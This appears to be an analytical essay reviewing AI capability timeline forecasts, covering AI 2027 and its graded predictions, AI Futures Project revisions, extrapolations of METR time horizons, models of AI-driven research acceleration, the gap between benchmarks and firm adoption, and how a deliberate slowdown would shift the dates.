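Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the contributors, suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, though many readers took it for the writers' central forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, still considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median had moved to 2028. A median can fall later than the most likely year. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably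 come later. The other contributors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonable arguments for expecting a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 had a little over two. Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than those arguments had suggested.

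In December, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. The new model put full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming.

### Forecasts made in 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, and by July new data had raised it to about 0.75. The scenario's decisive year ran from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives a period from late 2027 to mid-2029, the range they gave. At 0.75, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028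 (calculated).

The overall score of 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%. A critique at Second Thoughts points out that programmers sped up by only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the overall score mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the graders replied that the leading laboratories' revenue, at first 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. The 17% is more relevant to a firm thinking about delegation, although high revenue shows that customers find the models worth paying for.

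In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland made a similar change, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI system reaches this milestone when a leading laboratory would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A commenter on a forum copy of the update gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research, with a 25% chance by mid-2028. On reflection, the commenter moved to slightly later dates and said these views were not very stable.

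The project had until then used METR's time horizons to decide how capable an automated coder must be. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, named two large weaknesses of that method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. They came to prefer a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a laboratory's engineers. They estimate how fast this quantity doubles:

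uplift − 1

Subtracting 1 from uplift makes the starting value zero when AI gives no help. As an invented example, suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, so the value is 0.5. If that value doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after a year and a half. The method avoids having to define very long tasks, but it needs a reliable estimate of uplift, and METR's trials had shown that uplift is hard to measure. The new methods moved the project's dates only slightly earlier.

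In October, Malo and colleagues calculated when METR's trend would reach various task lengths:

| Target | Success rate | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

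Their earliest date for tasks that take a work month is five months later than the one calculated from Claude Mythos Preview. They used a doubling time of 129 days and started from the fitted line instead of the newest model. They left that model out because its time horizon was beyond the range that METR can measure reliably.

The faster trend gives an interval of April 2027 to February 2028 for AI to reach 50% success on tasks that take a person a month of work. The slower trend gives a date nine months after that interval ends. The interval accounts only for variation between models, not for the choice of starting year or the limited set of tasks, so it makes the date look much more certain than it is. Malo and colleagues present the dates as extrapolations of a benchmark, not forecasts of when software customers will switch.

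### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts far more than any earlier evidence had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. This figure is the normal pace plus 80% of METR's estimated 90% increase (calculated). Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

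All the contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. A laboratory with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it, even if it could otherwise employ the best in the world. The contributors also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

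| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste (judgement about which ideas to pursue) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The project's own model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

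The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it appears, because most of them depend on about a year of data from one company, Anthropic. An error in that data, or in METR's reading of it, would affect several rows at once. METR's range for the speed-up goes down to 1.3, and METR gave little weight to staff reports.

Another problem with the earliest date is that the project got it by keeping only the small minority of its model's runs that had predicted such a large speed-up. This is reasonable if the model is sound and one of its unlikely cases has occurred. But when a model puts odds of 25 to 1 against something that then happens, the model itself may be wrong, and the remaining runs may be no better at predicting 2027 than the discarded ones. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but could not reach a firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the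 matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

Other people who follow the subject closely were more cautious. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if none existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He thinks some forecasters are overreacting and treating a possibility as the baseline. Mother Jones notes that the people making the most alarmed forecasts come from a small community where many know each other, and that many of their premises remain disputed. Several of them moved their dates earlier in the same month after reading the same METR report, so those changes shouldn't count as independent findings.

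### A task, a job or every occupation

Forecasters often disagree because they are predicting dates for different events. An AI could reach 50% success on month-long benchmark tasks while people still choose the tasks, explain them and deal with the failures. An automated coder would have to be worth more to a laboratory than its entire engineering staff. The median researcher in OpenAI's survey valued current agents much lower, at 40% of a team's staff.

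The largest gap appears in a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, where the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap is real, because full automation also requires employers to use the technology. But it is hard to see why adoption would take two or three generations once machines are better than people at every task, and differences in wording alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The two medians were also 13 and 48 years earlier than in a survey taken one year before, which makes them poor evidence for any particular decade.

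That survey dates from 2023, before reasoning models. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can predict future events, have shifted much more. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts there for general AI moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for questions that include robotics.

They suggest concrete events that should make planners reconsider long timelines, such as an AI completing a software project of several weeks without help. The rebuilding of gotree in MirrorCode came close to this, though the AI had an unusually complete specification.

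### Does AI speed up its own development?

Forecasts for 2027 depend on AI research accelerating further, or at least keeping its new pace. Tadepalli built a mathematical model of when such an acceleration could sustain itself without more chips or staff. AI can help research in two ways, by learning to do more kinds of research task or by doing more work on the same chips. Tadepalli argues that neither can replace the other. No number of first-year students would match a brilliant researcher, and if a brilliant AI system uses too much computing power, too few copies of it can run at once.

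For each kind of improvement, the model asks how many times it doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates for good only if both numbers are greater than 1:

min(efficiency returns, capability returns) > 1

Tadepalli estimated capability returns of 3.45 from the growth of METR's horizons, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency returns was lower, at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations that drew every input from its uncertainty range.

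The 49% result mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency will grow. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced a lasting acceleration, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so two careful forecasters can choose different estimates and reach opposite conclusions about whether a lasting acceleration will happen.

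Even the central estimate implies a slow start, because at returns of 1.07, doubling the total research effort would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5% (2^0.07, calculated). An abrupt takeoff in 2027 would need considerably higher returns or inputs from outside the loop, such as more chips. The model also ignores the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments holds research back, so the true chance could be lower. The true chance could also be higher, because the model assumes a fixed chip supply while the real one is growing.

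### From a capable model to a firm's workflow

The date when AI can produce something also differs from the date when people can use it. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, an open-source project to reproduce 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop and Excel. In 12 days, agents and contributors produced 2.6 million lines of code, but no substitute that a business could rely on. The project's own plans rated the programs a median of 50% ready for real work, and none had left the early stages of testing.

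In a 2026 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, only 18.6% of the developers who build software in-house said they were doing so to replace a paid supplier. Malo and colleagues propose checking by 2028 whether that share has risen. Government data put the share of US firms using AI at 22%, which suggests that firms adopt AI more slowly than benchmark scores improve. A firm planning for delegation should therefore treat a crossing date as the earliest time to begin a trial, and allow more time to find out which tasks it can delegate and to set up checks.

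### How the forecasts have fared

Simple extensions of METR's trend have so far predicted slower progress than occurred. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to the 50% horizons of models released before February 2025. All eight later frontier models exceeded its predictions, and their median horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted. At seven months per doubling, that gap equals 13 months of progress (calculated).

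Expectations about AI's effect on research were also too low, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. The top of his range still reaches the bottom of METR's, so his forecast has not clearly failed.

Scenarios that assumed faster-than-exponential growth predicted progress too early. *AI 2027* forecast faster progress than occurred on most of its measures, and Naam calculates that it overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. The scenario was more accurate about AI's contribution to research. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the research speed-up at Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario.

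So the forecasts have been too slow on some measures and too fast on others. Benchmark horizons grew faster than the old trend, but agents' reliable performance on real work fell far short of the fast scenarios. Forecasters have also revised their dates often. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 within a few months, as thezvi reports. A forecaster whose median can move three years because of one study should give a range at least three years wide, and a firm that relies on the forecast should use a range at least as wide.

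### What a deliberate slowdown would change

Nearly all these dates assume that developers work at full speed. If everything else stays the same, a pause in training, such as those of 2026, delays a target by the length of the pause. A slower pace lengthens the wait proportionally. The table shows both effects for two of the waits calculated earlier.

| Wait at full speed | With a six-month pause | At half the pace |
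|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| 51 months | 57 months | 102 months |

A real pause could cause a shorter delay than this, because researchers can keep improving their methods while training is stopped, and chips that arrive during the pause can be used afterwards. If only one laboratory pauses, its own models fall behind, but progress at the frontier is delayed only if its rivals also slow down or were already behind. Lifland and colleagues therefore call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

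A slowdown would most affect forecasts that depend on AI speeding up research. Without a new generation of models, research would not get its next speedup, and each later step would start from a slower pace. Moving people to other work has a similar but milder effect. At OpenAI, documented time spent on safety and alignment research rose 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing researchers switched to it.

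Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters say how their dates would change under different policies. This would make forecasts more useful for decisions and easier to check. If the laboratories agree to slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, nobody will be able to tell whether the November forecast was wrong, because it applied only if there was no such agreement.
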